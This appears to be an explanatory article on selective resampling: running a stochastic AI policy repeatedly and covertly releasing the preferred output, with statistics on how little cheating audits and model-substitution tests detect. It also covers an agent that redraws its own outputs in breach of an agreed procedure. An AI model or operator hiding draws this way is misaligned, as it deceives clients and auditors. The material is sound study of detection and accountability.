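# Selective resampling and output grinding: hidden deviation from a stochastic policy

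## Sampling, seeds and the cryptographic tools involved

Selective resampling is a form of cheating in which someone runs an honest random process several times on the same request and releases the result they prefer as though it were the only one. Here the process is an AI model, usually a large language model, that follows a stochastic policy, which is a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs rather than one fixed output. An operator's reference policy is the stochastic policy it has declared and accepts being judged by. A hidden draw is a run whose output the operator neither releases nor reports. In output grinding, the automated version of selective resampling, the operator searches over seeds (the numbers from which software computes its random choices), nonces (arbitrary numbers added to an input) or variants of the request until it finds an output it likes.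 Designers of blockchain protocols use "grinding" for the same kind of search.

The practice is hard to detect because every released output could have come from honest sampling, so an outsider cannot identify the selection from any single output. They have to check where the random numbers came from and what record the operator kept of its runs. Both checks depend on how the model samples and on a few cryptographic tools.

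### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more probability, and a low one puts nearly all of it on the highest-scoring token.

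*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute has only four possible next tokens, each of which triggers a different action. At a temperature of 1, the tokens' scores give the probabilities below. The last column is a running total.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
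| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.839 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.981 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The software chooses a token by inverse-transform sampling. It draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes the first token whose cumulative probability exceeds u. If u = 0.71, which is between 0.637 and 0.839, the agent escalates the case. If u = 0.40, it looks up the order. It denies the request only when u is at least 0.981, which happens about one time in fifty. The method works because the cumulative probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as its token's probability, and a uniform draw lands in an interval with a probability equal to that interval's length.

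The software then appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and a new u determines the next token. An early difference can therefore grow. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token may only change the phrasing of a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it can change which tool the agent calls, what it learns from the tool, and everything it does afterwards.

Inverse-transform sampling is the easiest method to follow, but it is not the most common. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying that a provider has run a model correctly, reports that most modern inference engines use the Gumbel-max trick because it is more efficient on graphics processors. The engine adds a random amount, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Both methods give every token its proper probability, and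 in both the random numbers determine the choice once the scores are computed, so the rest of the argument applies to either.

In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so there is no random draw and no seed to search over. An operator could still try different wordings of the request.

### What a seed fixes

The number u usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like random draws for practical purposes. The generator starts from a seed, and the same seed always yields the same stream of numbers.

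A run of a stochastic policy is therefore repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), input, sampling settings and seed, they compute the same probabilities and receive the same u at the first step, so they choose the same token. Their texts are then still identical and their generators have advanced by the same amount, so they also choose the same token at every later step. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to show this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small and very old language model. The script samples 40 tokens from each copy under a shared seed, and on an ordinary processor the two sequences should match exactly.

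The match is not quite exact on production hardware, because tiny rounding differences in the scores occasionally change which token is chosen when the scores are close. Karvonen and colleagues still found that over 98% of tokens agreed when a verifier recomputed a provider's tokens with the same seed, and that there were typically only two or three candidates where the tokens differed.

Let x be the input, s the seed and y the output. Before anyone sets the seed, y is a sample from a distribution π(· | x). Once the seed is set, y = f(x, s), where f is a deterministic function. An operator can declare π in full, including the weights, numerical precision and temperature, and follow it faithfully at every step. But if the operator is free to choose s, it can still choose y from the outputs that π allows. If π gives an output a probability of 0.3, about three in ten seeds produce it, so the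 operator can find one in a few tries.

### Five cryptographic tools

**Hash commitment.** A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. To commit to a seed, the operator joins it to some random padding, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Later it reveals the seed and the padding, and anyone can hash them again and compare. The operator cannot swap the seed after publishing the hash (cryptographers call this binding), and nobody can work out the seed from the hash before the reveal (hiding). Hiding depends on the padding, because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a client could otherwise hash them all to find the match. *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking language-model work spread over several machines, uses hash commitments. Each machine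 first posts a hash that binds it to its intermediate results. The protocol combines the hashes into a public seed only after all of them are in, and this seed decides which positions the checkers will inspect. A machine that falsifies its results therefore cannot know in advance which positions will be checked. A commitment does not restrict how the committer chose the value.

**Digital signature.** The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes to data and to authenticate the signer. They add that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signer issued the message,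 and that the signer cannot easily deny it later. This third use matters more in a dispute, because a client who holds a signed ruling can prove to a court that the operator issued it. But if the operator generated ten rulings and signed only one, that signature is still valid and doesn't reveal the other nine.

**Append-only log.** An append-only log is a record whose keeper can add entries but cannot remove or alter any without detection. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that authenticate websites. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies it in detail. Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single hash, the root. This structure, called a Merkle tree, allows two kinds of short proof. An inclusion proof shows anyone who holds the root that a given entry is in the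 log, and it takes at most 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A consistency proof shows anyone who kept an old root that the current log still contains all the old entries in the same order.

Both guarantees are relative to the root a user holds, so the keeper can maintain two logs and show different users different ones. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism lets them compare what they saw. *RFC 9943*, a proposed internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues that generalises the design to other kinds of record, calls this equivocation. It also states that a log does not stop a dishonest party from making false statements, but makes that party accountable for the statements it registered. Neither proof can reveal an entry that nobody submitted.

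A **verifiable random function (VRF)** is a keyed function that produces one pseudorandom output per input, along with a proof that the output is correct. *RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output and proof for an input, such as a case number, but anyone with the public key can check them. The output is unique, meaning that the holder cannot produce valid proofs for two different outputs under the same public key and input. It is also pseudorandom, meaning that it looks like noise to anyone without the secret key until the holder shows the proof.

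The output is unpredictable only to others, since the key-holder can compute it for any input at any time. Some constructions also guarantee uniqueness only if the holder generated its keys correctly. Goldberg and colleagues rule those out for any application that has to withstand a dishonest key-holder, which includes checking an operator suspected of grinding. Their elliptic-curve version guarantees uniqueness even when an adversary picks the key, but their RSA version does not.

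A **randomness beacon** is a public source that emits unpredictable random values on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one, and its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the design. About once a minute, the beacon publishes a pulse of 512 random bits, made by combining the output of at least two separate generators. Each pulse carries an index, a timestamp, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse, so that, according to NIST, not even the source can rewrite a past value undetected. Everyone gets the same guarantee at the same moment that the value was not public before its release time and has not changed since. NIST suggests using beacons to assign court cases to judges, among other things, which raises much the same worry as an arbitration agent. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a protocol for checking language-model runs, includes a measured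 grinding attack with a beacon as the control.

Users of a single beacon still have to trust its operator not to leak a pulse early or pick a convenient one. The design partly addresses this by giving users a way to combine pulses from several beacons securely. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) published the design as a draft, which NIST was still developing in January 2025.

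### The arbitration example

An online marketplace might use an AI arbitration agent to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. In a common kind of dispute, the buyer claims that a parcel arrived damaged, the seller blames the courier, and the photographs are inconclusive. In these disputes, the honest policy rules for the seller with probability 0.3 and for the buyer with probability 0.7. These probabilities apply to whole runs. The agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it reaches a verdict, each with its own draw, and over many seeds the seller wins 30% of the runs. We can picture the entire run as a single draw of u, with the seller winning whenever u falls below 0.3.

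Suppose also that the marketplace keeps its commission when a sale stands and loses it when the buyer gets a refund, so it has a reason to prefer a verdict against the buyer. Four parties matter, and they differ mainly in what they can see.

| Party | Role | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The marketplace. It runs the agent on its own machines and decides which output to release. | Everything: the model, the case file, the seeds, and every output of every run |
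| Client | The buyer or the seller in the dispute. | Its own submissions and the ruling it receives |
| Auditor | An outsider who checks whether the operator's rulings follow the reference policy. | The reference policy, the released rulings, and whatever commitments, proofs or logs the operator hands over |
| Agent | The model together with the software that feeds it the case and reads off the verdict. | The case file for the current run |

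An honest agent on its tenth run of a case cannot detect the nine earlier runs unless the operator includes that information in its input. It can follow the reference policy exactly on every run and still be used in a biased process. Some agents, however, control their own calls to a model and can request ten answers and pass on only one. These agents have the operator's powers and belong in the operator's row rather than the agent's.

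Now a new dispute comes in, and the operator runs the agent on it ten times, each with a different seed. On average, three of the ten runs end in a ruling for the seller. The operator releases one of these, signed and with its seed attached, and deletes the other nine outputs. The buyer has little reason for suspicion, since the honest agent would have given this ruling three times in ten. The auditor can rerun the model with the attached seed and will get the same ruling, because that run really took place. Any remaining record of the other nine runs exists only on the operator's machines.

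## When drawing again counts as deviation

The marketplace can say in its defence that its honest agent did produce the ruling against the buyer. Whether the operator deviated from its reference policy depends on which of at least three standards we use for conforming to a stochastic policy.

### Three standards of conformity

Under the possibility standard, an output y conforms if the reference policy gives it a positive probability on the input x (π(y | x) > 0). An auditor who has the policy can check each output separately.

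Under the distribution standard, outputs conform if the operator's process releases each one with the probability the policy gives it. In the inconclusive disputes, about 30% of the rulings should favour the seller. A single ruling is almost no evidence either way, so an auditor needs many. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach to providers that misreport how many tokens a model generated. It treats the audit as a sequential hypothesis test, in which the auditor reassesses the evidence after each new report.

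Under the procedure standard, an output conforms if the operator obtained it in the declared way. For the marketplace, that means drawing a fresh seed, running the agent once and releasing the result. In their work on accountable algorithms, Kroll and colleagues call a similar standard procedural regularity.

An operator that follows the declared procedure also gets the distribution right, and an operator that gets the distribution right releases no impossible outputs. Neither implication works in reverse:

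| What the operator does | Possible outputs? | Right distribution? | Declared procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent once and releases the ruling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs it twice and flips a coin to decide which ruling to release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs it ten times and releases a ruling for the seller if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Releases a text that the policy cannot produce | No | No | No |

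Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, work out a case where a provider exploits the gaps between these standards. In self-consistency, a provider has the model answer the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The user pays for every attempt. To rule out padding, the provider commits to a stopping rule that fixes when the answers so far are enough to settle the majority, and it shows the user the whole sequence. Qiu and colleagues call a sequence compatible if the rule triggers at the last answer and at no earlier one. This is a possibility standard, and a dishonest provider can meet it with genuine extra draws. In their simplest example, the rule is to stop as soon as any answer has appeared twice:

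1. The model answers A and then A again. An honest provider stops here and bills for two answers.
2. The dishonest provider draws once more and gets B. The sequence A, A, B would expose it, so it moves B forward and has A, B, A, which is compatible.
3. It draws C and does the same, which gives A, B, C, A.
4. It draws another A. No rearrangement of this kind can make a fifth answer look necessary, so it discards the draw and bills for four.

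All four answers came from the advertised model. An auditor could still test the sequence statistically by dividing its probability under this cheating method by its probability under honest sampling. Qiu and colleagues have the auditor flag a provider when this ratio reaches 10, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider to at most 10%. For A, B, C, A, the ratio is three times the probability of A, so it cannot exceed 3. With longer sequences, the provider computes the ratio itself and stops before it reaches 10. In tests with a small Llama model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the provider added 101 answers per question on average. The median was 5, because a few questions accounted for most of the added answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the median was zero. The provider can add more answers without being flagged when the two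 leading answers are nearly tied.

The paper describes the padded sequences as "statistically indistinguishable" from honest ones, which I think overstates it.

The threshold of 10 is a conservative substitute for the exact cutoff, which is usually intractable to compute. The test is applied to one sequence at a time, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could constrain the provider more by pooling evidence across many queries. But the provider breaks the declared procedure with its first extra draw, whether or not an audit detects it.

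### The argument that nothing went wrong

The marketplace's defence, written out in full, goes like this:

1. Every ruling that the marketplace released is one that the reference policy could produce.
2. An operator deviates from a stochastic policy only if it releases an output that the policy could not produce.
3. Therefore the marketplace did not deviate.

The claim about the rulings is true, since each came from a real run, but the definition of deviation is too narrow. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can produce any text unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Under that definition, the marketplace would still conform if an employee wrote the rulings by hand, or if it ruled for the seller in every inconclusive dispute for a year. The declared probability wouldn't matter either, because the same rulings are possible at 0.3 and at 0.9.

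Many services cut off unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, each token is drawn only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This makes some outputs impossible, so the possibility standard can rule them out. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, measured how much a provider that charges by the token could still overcharge under such a standard. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so "Damascus" might be two tokens (Dam, ascus) or four (Da, ma, s, cus), and the provider earns more by reporting four. Suppose that users can see the token probabilities and will dispute any token outside the top-p set. Finding the version with the most tokens that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But by using a simple method that splits a few tokens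 and checks the result, a provider could still overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99. The figure fell to 1.8% at p = 0.95 and 0.28% at p = 0.90, so a strict cutoff removes most of the gain.

These results are for a fairly high temperature of 1.3, and the method worked only at temperatures above 1. But the provider reports tokens the model never generated and still meets the standard, so meeting it hardly shows that an operator did not select among outputs.

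### Conduct that nobody can tell from the protocol

A better defence of the marketplace starts from how little anyone can infer from an output. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), an external selector chose between a truthful and a false answer. It returned the false one about 53% of the time, although the model preferred the truthful one in most of the tested states. Someone who read only the transcripts could easily have blamed the model for the false answers.

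In *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, Morio and Künnemann (2020) define accountability in security protocols as the ability to identify malicious parties. They point out that no method can find every dishonest party, because one may behave in a way that nobody can distinguish from following the protocol. Some earlier work counted any record that honest parties could not have produced as malicious behaviour. Morio and Künnemann call that definition unreasonable for security because it assumes that someone can observe all communication and it condemns harmless deviations. They also quote Jagadeesan and colleagues, who admit that the only auditor sure to catch every offender is one who blames everybody capable of dishonesty. Morio and Künnemann instead choose a security property that holds whenever everyone follows the protocol, and blame only the parties whose deviation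 causes a violation.

The marketplace can build on this by arguing that it would be more sensible to define misconduct by the output, which other people can see. If nobody can tell ten runs from one, nobody can enforce a rule against ten runs, an honest operator cannot prove that it kept the rule, and a disappointed buyer can accuse any operator of breaking it.

This is a good argument about when to blame someone, but it doesn't settle what counts as deviation. Morio and Künnemann write that parties can deviate through hidden channels and that nobody can detect all of them, which would be a contradiction if undetectable conduct were never a deviation. What people can distinguish also depends on their evidence. A buyer with one ruling cannot tell ten runs from one, but an auditor with a thousand rulings probably can, and so can anyone who reads the marketplace's server records. If deviation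 meant detectable deviation, the same ten runs would become a deviation when someone found the records.

Morio and Künnemann's approach requires designers to define protocols so that deviating parties leave public evidence of violations. For an arbitration service, the property could be that the operator runs the agent exactly once per dispute. Designers would still have to make breaches visible. Until they do, one convenient ruling does not give an auditor grounds to accuse a particular operator.

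### Best of n is a policy too

Drawing several times is not wrong in itself. In best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers, the software draws n outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat the result as a sample from a new policy, π^(n). If no two outputs have the same score, its probabilities are

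π^(n)(y | x) = F(y | x)^n − F⁻(y | x)^n

Here F(y | x) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y | x) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F^n. Subtracting the probability that all n score strictly lower leaves the probability that the best draw is y. With n = 1, the formula reduces to the reference policy. In the paper's simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n then returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which is 7/8 for three draws.

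A marketplace that always runs the agent ten times and releases the ruling that earns it the most is therefore following a stochastic policy exactly, but not the one it declared. If it had announced this procedure in its terms, it would conform to its reference policy. Buyers would still have good reason to call the procedure unfair, but that complaint is separate from deviation, and they could make it before using the service.

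The formula gives another reason to reject the possibility standard. For every n, π^(n) gives an output a positive probability exactly when the original policy does. So if only impossible outputs counted as deviations, someone who promised to run the agent once could run it a thousand times and pick the best output without deviating.

A useful declaration must include both the number of draws and the criterion for choosing among them. "We may sample several times and release the best answer" does not fix a policy, because different meanings of "best" give different policies.

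### Hard cases

An advertised best-of-n service is the easiest case. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older interface to its models, documents an option called best_of. The client can ask for up to 20 completions, and the server returns the one with the highest log probability per token, roughly the one whose tokens were most probable on average. The client may never see the others, but this is not a deviation, because OpenAI has stated how many completions are drawn and how one is chosen. It would be a deviation if the server drew 40 completions or returned the longest one.

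Some declared procedures are harder to write down as a formula. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents work on one request and a leader agent combines their findings into the answer. The user receives only the leader's output and tool calls, but pays for the tokens of all the agents. The user knows the procedure in outline but could not calculate the distribution of its outputs, and so can hold xAI to the number of agents but not to any particular probabilities.

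Published test scores show why the declaration matters. Anthropic reported that its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, averaged over 10 trials. It also reported a score of 82%, labeled "high compute". Research & Development World explains that the second figure came from sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. If Anthropic had presented 82% as the single-run score, the claim would have been false even though the patches were the same.

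When the software cannot parse an agent's tool call, it discards the call and samples again. The result is a draw from the reference policy restricted to well-formed outputs. An operator can declare that restricted policy, but if it doesn't, the retries may change outcomes more than it expects. Suppose that the command for a refund has more fields than the command for rejecting a claim, and that the agent gets the refund command wrong one time in five. Of all first attempts, 56% are then valid rulings for the buyer, 30% are valid rulings for the seller, and 14% fail. After retries, the seller wins 0.30/0.86 of the disputes, or about 35% instead of the declared 30%, even though nobody intended this.

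Regeneration after a safety filter fires has the same structure, except that the filter tests content. An operator could hide a preference in the filter, for instance by making it fire more often on rulings for the buyer. Undeclared regeneration is therefore a deviation even when the motive is good. An operator may want to keep the filter's details secret to prevent evasion, but can still declare that the filter exists, state how often it will redraw, and report each time the filter fires. OpenAI's interface has a status for such reports, which tells the client that the server omitted content because of a filter.

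When a user presses "regenerate", the user draws again and sees every result. The operator conforms because it treats each press as a new request and runs the model once for it, but the user may not conform. A seller who regenerates an AI's opinion on a dispute ten times and shows the buyer only the favourable one, as what the AI concluded, is selectively resampling with respect to the buyer. Clients of the OpenAI interface can also grind, because it lets them request up to 128 completions at once and supply their own seed, although it does not guarantee that the same seed will reproduce the same output.

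The least clear case is an agent that samples itself repeatedly before making an offer in a negotiation. It might draft twenty offers, estimate how the other side would respond to each, and send the most promising. In ordinary bargaining this is just preparation, like drafting several letters and sending one. The agent has made no promise about how it chooses, so there is no reference policy to deviate from. But if the two sides had agreed to settle a deadlock by having the agent draw a price of 40 or 60 with equal probability, the agent would break that agreement by redrawing until it got the number it liked.

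This case also shows that a declaration has to specify where a run begins and ends. The twenty drafts are part of one run if the declared policy covers the whole process up to sending the offer, but nineteen of them are hidden draws if it covers a single call to the model.

### Who gains from hidden selection

The marketplace gains because it has a stake in the verdict. A company that publishes test scores also has a stake, and the two Claude figures differ by almost five percentage points. Even a provider that doesn't care about the answer has a motive because of billing.

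Artola Velasco and colleagues model the user as a principal who pays an agent, the provider, to do a task. The provider's profit is what it charges for the reported tokens, minus the cost of generating the output and of running any scheme to misreport it. Because the user cannot see the generation, the provider can act against the user's interests unobserved, a problem economists call moral hazard. Competition can make this worse. A provider that advertises half an honest rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens earns the same amount per answer, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

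Some evidence suggests that the temptation is real. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways a provider could make a model write more without telling the user, such as adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. On each of four models, every method made the average output more than 10.2 times its normal length, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. They then audited 15 real services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with such inflation.

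Chen and colleagues flag any undisclosed intervention that increases the bill, even one that the provider says improves the answers, so a flag does not prove an intent to overcharge. These methods also change how the model generates text rather than select among honest draws, so the audit is evidence of the incentive but not of selective resampling.

A provider that charges by the token could also draw several honest answers and release the longest. It would pay for the discarded answers itself, so it would profit only if the extra length brought in more than they cost. The padding scheme that Qiu and colleagues describe largely avoids this expense, because the provider bills the user for most of the extra draws.

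## What selection gains, what it costs and what trace it leaves

A marketplace that wants rulings for the seller needs very few hidden draws to get them. If one run produces an outcome with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. An operator that releases the outcome whenever it turns up therefore releases it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, the seller wins 51% of the inconclusive disputes when the operator draws twice, 83% when it draws five times and 97% when it draws ten times.

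This probability is never more than np, because the chance that at least one run succeeds cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The bound is uninformative for common outcomes (with p = 0.3 and five draws it gives 1.5) but almost exact for rare ones. With ten draws, a one-in-a-thousand outcome has a 0.00996 probability of appearing at least once, and the bound is 0.01. Selection therefore works well for changing the result in close cases but poorly for getting outputs that the model hardly ever produces. To have an even chance of getting a one-in-a-million ruling, the operator would need about 700,000 runs.

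### Choosing by a score

The operator may care about more than who wins. For example, it could score each ruling by how unlikely the loser is to appeal and release the one with the highest score.

Let F be the probability that a single draw scores s or less, as in the best-of-n formula given earlier. The best of n draws then scores s or less with probability F^n. Differentiating with respect to s gives the density of the released score, which is the honest density multiplied by nF^(n−1). For two draws the factor is 2F, so an output at the top becomes twice as likely, a median output stays as likely as before, and outputs near the bottom almost disappear. Since F is at most 1, no output becomes more than n times as likely.

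The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence of selection one released output gives, on average, to someone who can see the score. It is the mean of the logarithm of the factor above, measured in nats. That logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln F, and the mean of ln F is −1/n for the best of n draws, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this formula is exact for continuous scores under mild conditions. Several earlier papers had treated it as exact for models with a limited number of possible outputs, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound in that case.

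Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For two draws it is 0.25. The difference is largest for the event that the score is above the median, which has probability 0.5 under honest sampling and 0.75 under selection.

| Draws | Seller wins (p = 0.3) | Mean of the best normal score, in standard deviations | Divergence (nats) | Total variation distance |
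|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2.51 | 3.62 | 0.95 |

The third column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The first extra draw raises the mean score by more than half a standard deviation, while going from ten draws to a hundred raises it by less than one.

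Mroueh also gives a ceiling on the gain. If the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy with a divergence of D from the reference policy can raise the mean score by more than √(2D) standard deviations. For ten draws, the ceiling is 1.67 standard deviations, and best-of-ten reaches 1.54. An operator that keeps the best of n gets more than 90% of the largest gain possible at the same divergence. Scores with heavier tails allow larger gains.

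### What the draws cost

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by TokenRhythm Technologies on detecting providers that secretly answer with a cheaper model, reports a cost of $29.92 for its main collection of 143,955 responses, or about a fiftieth of a cent per response. These responses were at most 400 tokens long and came mostly from fairly small models. A long run on a frontier model costs much more, so suppose that the arbitration agent costs 2 cents per run, about a hundred times as much.

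Suppose also that the marketplace earns a $5 commission when a sale stands. After a ruling for the buyer, one more run has a 30% chance of saving the commission, so it is worth $1.50 on average and costs 2 cents. If that run fails too, the next one is worth just as much, so an operator that cares only about the verdict gains by redrawing until the seller wins. At p = 0.3, this takes an average of 3.3 runs per dispute and costs less than 7 cents. Redrawing loses money only if the seller's chance of winning a run is below 1 in 250.

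A score gives a stopping point, because each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. Suppose scores are normally distributed and an improvement of one standard deviation is worth $1. If each draw costs 2 cents, the 22nd is the last whose expected gain covers its cost. If each draw costs 0.02 cents, it is worth making about 1,400.

Prices like these hardly deter anyone with a financial stake in the result. The trace that selection leaves is a more serious constraint. An operator that redraws until the seller wins will rule for the seller every time, and after six such rulings in a row, the odds that it is cheating rise from even to more than 1,000 to 1.

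### How many rulings expose it

A subtler operator draws twice in every inconclusive dispute and releases a ruling for the seller if it gets one. The auditor knows that the honest rate is 30% and wants to compare "one draw" with "two draws". Each ruling for the seller multiplies the odds of two draws by 0.51/0.30, or 1.7. Each ruling for the buyer multiplies them by 0.49/0.70, or 0.7. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises with each ruling by

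0.51 ln 1.7 + 0.49 ln 0.7 = 0.0958

Odds of 1,000 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 6.91, so an auditor who again starts from even odds can expect to reach them after about 72 rulings. Around half of all audits will take longer. If the operator had instead selected by a continuous score that the auditor could also compute, the divergence for two draws would be 0.193. Each ruling would then give about twice as much evidence as the verdict alone, and 36 rulings would be enough.

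The operator can hide much better by cheating less often. If it draws twice in only 1% of disputes, the seller's share rises from 30% to 30.21%. A conventional test would accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator and ask for a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one. If p₀ is the honest rate and p₁ the rate under selection, the number of rulings it needs is roughly

[(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

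| Disputes with a hidden second draw | Seller's share of rulings | Rulings needed | Verdicts changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 45 | 9 |
| 10% | 32.1% | 4,100 | 87 |
| 1% | 30.21% | 408,000 | 860 |

The last row would need about 660,000 rulings by the earlier standard of 1,000-to-1 odds. A marketplace with 1,000 inconclusive disputes a month would take 34 years to produce even 408,000. Cutting the rate of cheating by a factor of ten multiplies the number of rulings needed by about a hundred, so the operator changes roughly ten times as many verdicts before the test is likely to detect the cheating, as the last column shows.

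Even these figures apply only if the auditor knows the honest rate exactly. An error of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would be as large as the effect the auditor is looking for. If the auditor has to estimate the rate from a comparison sample of honest runs, it needs about 817,000 rulings and as many honest runs, which require access to the model and the case files.

The auditor's best hope is to guess which disputes the operator redraws. An operator that redraws in 1% of disputes will probably choose the 1% with the largest commissions. The seller wins 51% of the time in that group, and about 45 rulings from it are enough to detect the redrawing. The auditor would then need about 4,500 disputes in total, compared with 408,000 for the pooled test. If it doesn't know which group to examine and tests a hundred of them, it has to use a stricter threshold for each to avoid false accusations.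 It then needs about 105 rulings in the right group, or 10,500 disputes in total.

### Tests built to catch a swapped model

Researchers have designed several tests to detect substituted or altered models by comparing a provider's outputs with those of the model it advertises. Selection also changes the distribution of outputs, so an auditor might hope to detect it with the same tests.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare a provider's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model on the same prompts. The test checks whether outputs from the same source resemble each other more than outputs from different sources do. The version that worked best measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. The team ran simulations with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, answers of up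 to 50 tokens, and an average of ten samples per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as watermarks and reduced numerical precision. The team also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, at a cost of less than $1 per audit.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) score each output by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token the model gives the highest probability. A low score means that the text consists of tokens that were likely under the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one response from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model, and records where the provider's score falls among the other 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor then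 tests whether these positions are spread evenly, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues summarise a test's power across all possible rates of substitution as a single score, where 1 would mean certain detection at every rate. Their rank test scored 0.39 against a Gemma model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the discrepancy test scored 0.21. Both tests scored below 0.1 against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models. The rank test detected hidden jailbreak instructions much more easily, scoring at least 0.85.

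A test can detect a change only if it affects the features the test measures. The position-matching test in effect compares how often each token appears at each position, so it can't distinguish a model that writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. It can also be very sensitive to differences that don't matter. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it flagged a provider in every trial because the provider's texts lacked a leading space. When the space was restored, the detection rate fell to 21%.

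The rank test cannot detect selective resampling if rulings for the buyer and rulings for the seller have the same distribution of log-rank scores. By choosing verdicts, the operator can then change the mix of buyer and seller rulings from 30:70 to 51:49 without changing the overall distribution of scores. The test flags this operator no more often than an honest one, however many rulings the auditor collects.

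An operator that draws twice and releases the text with the lower log-rank makes the same number of hidden draws, but the rank test would detect it almost every time with 100 prompts, because the test statistic has an expected value of about 3.5 and the threshold is 0.46.

A real criterion will usually fall between these cases. If rulings for the seller average the 55th percentile of log-rank instead of the 50th, selecting them moves the mean percentile of all released rulings by only 1.5 points. Detecting that shift takes about 3,200 rulings, compared with 45 for an auditor that counts verdicts. A general-purpose test can therefore be much weaker than a simple count of the outcome being selected for. Zhu and colleagues require a score whose distribution differs whenever the models differ. They chose log-rank because it did best in their experiments on altered models, which give no evidence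 that it would track an operator's commission.

Occasional cheating weakens these tests too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed outputs from a large Llama model with outputs from its 8-bit version. When 20% of the outputs came from the 8-bit version, the discrepancy test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

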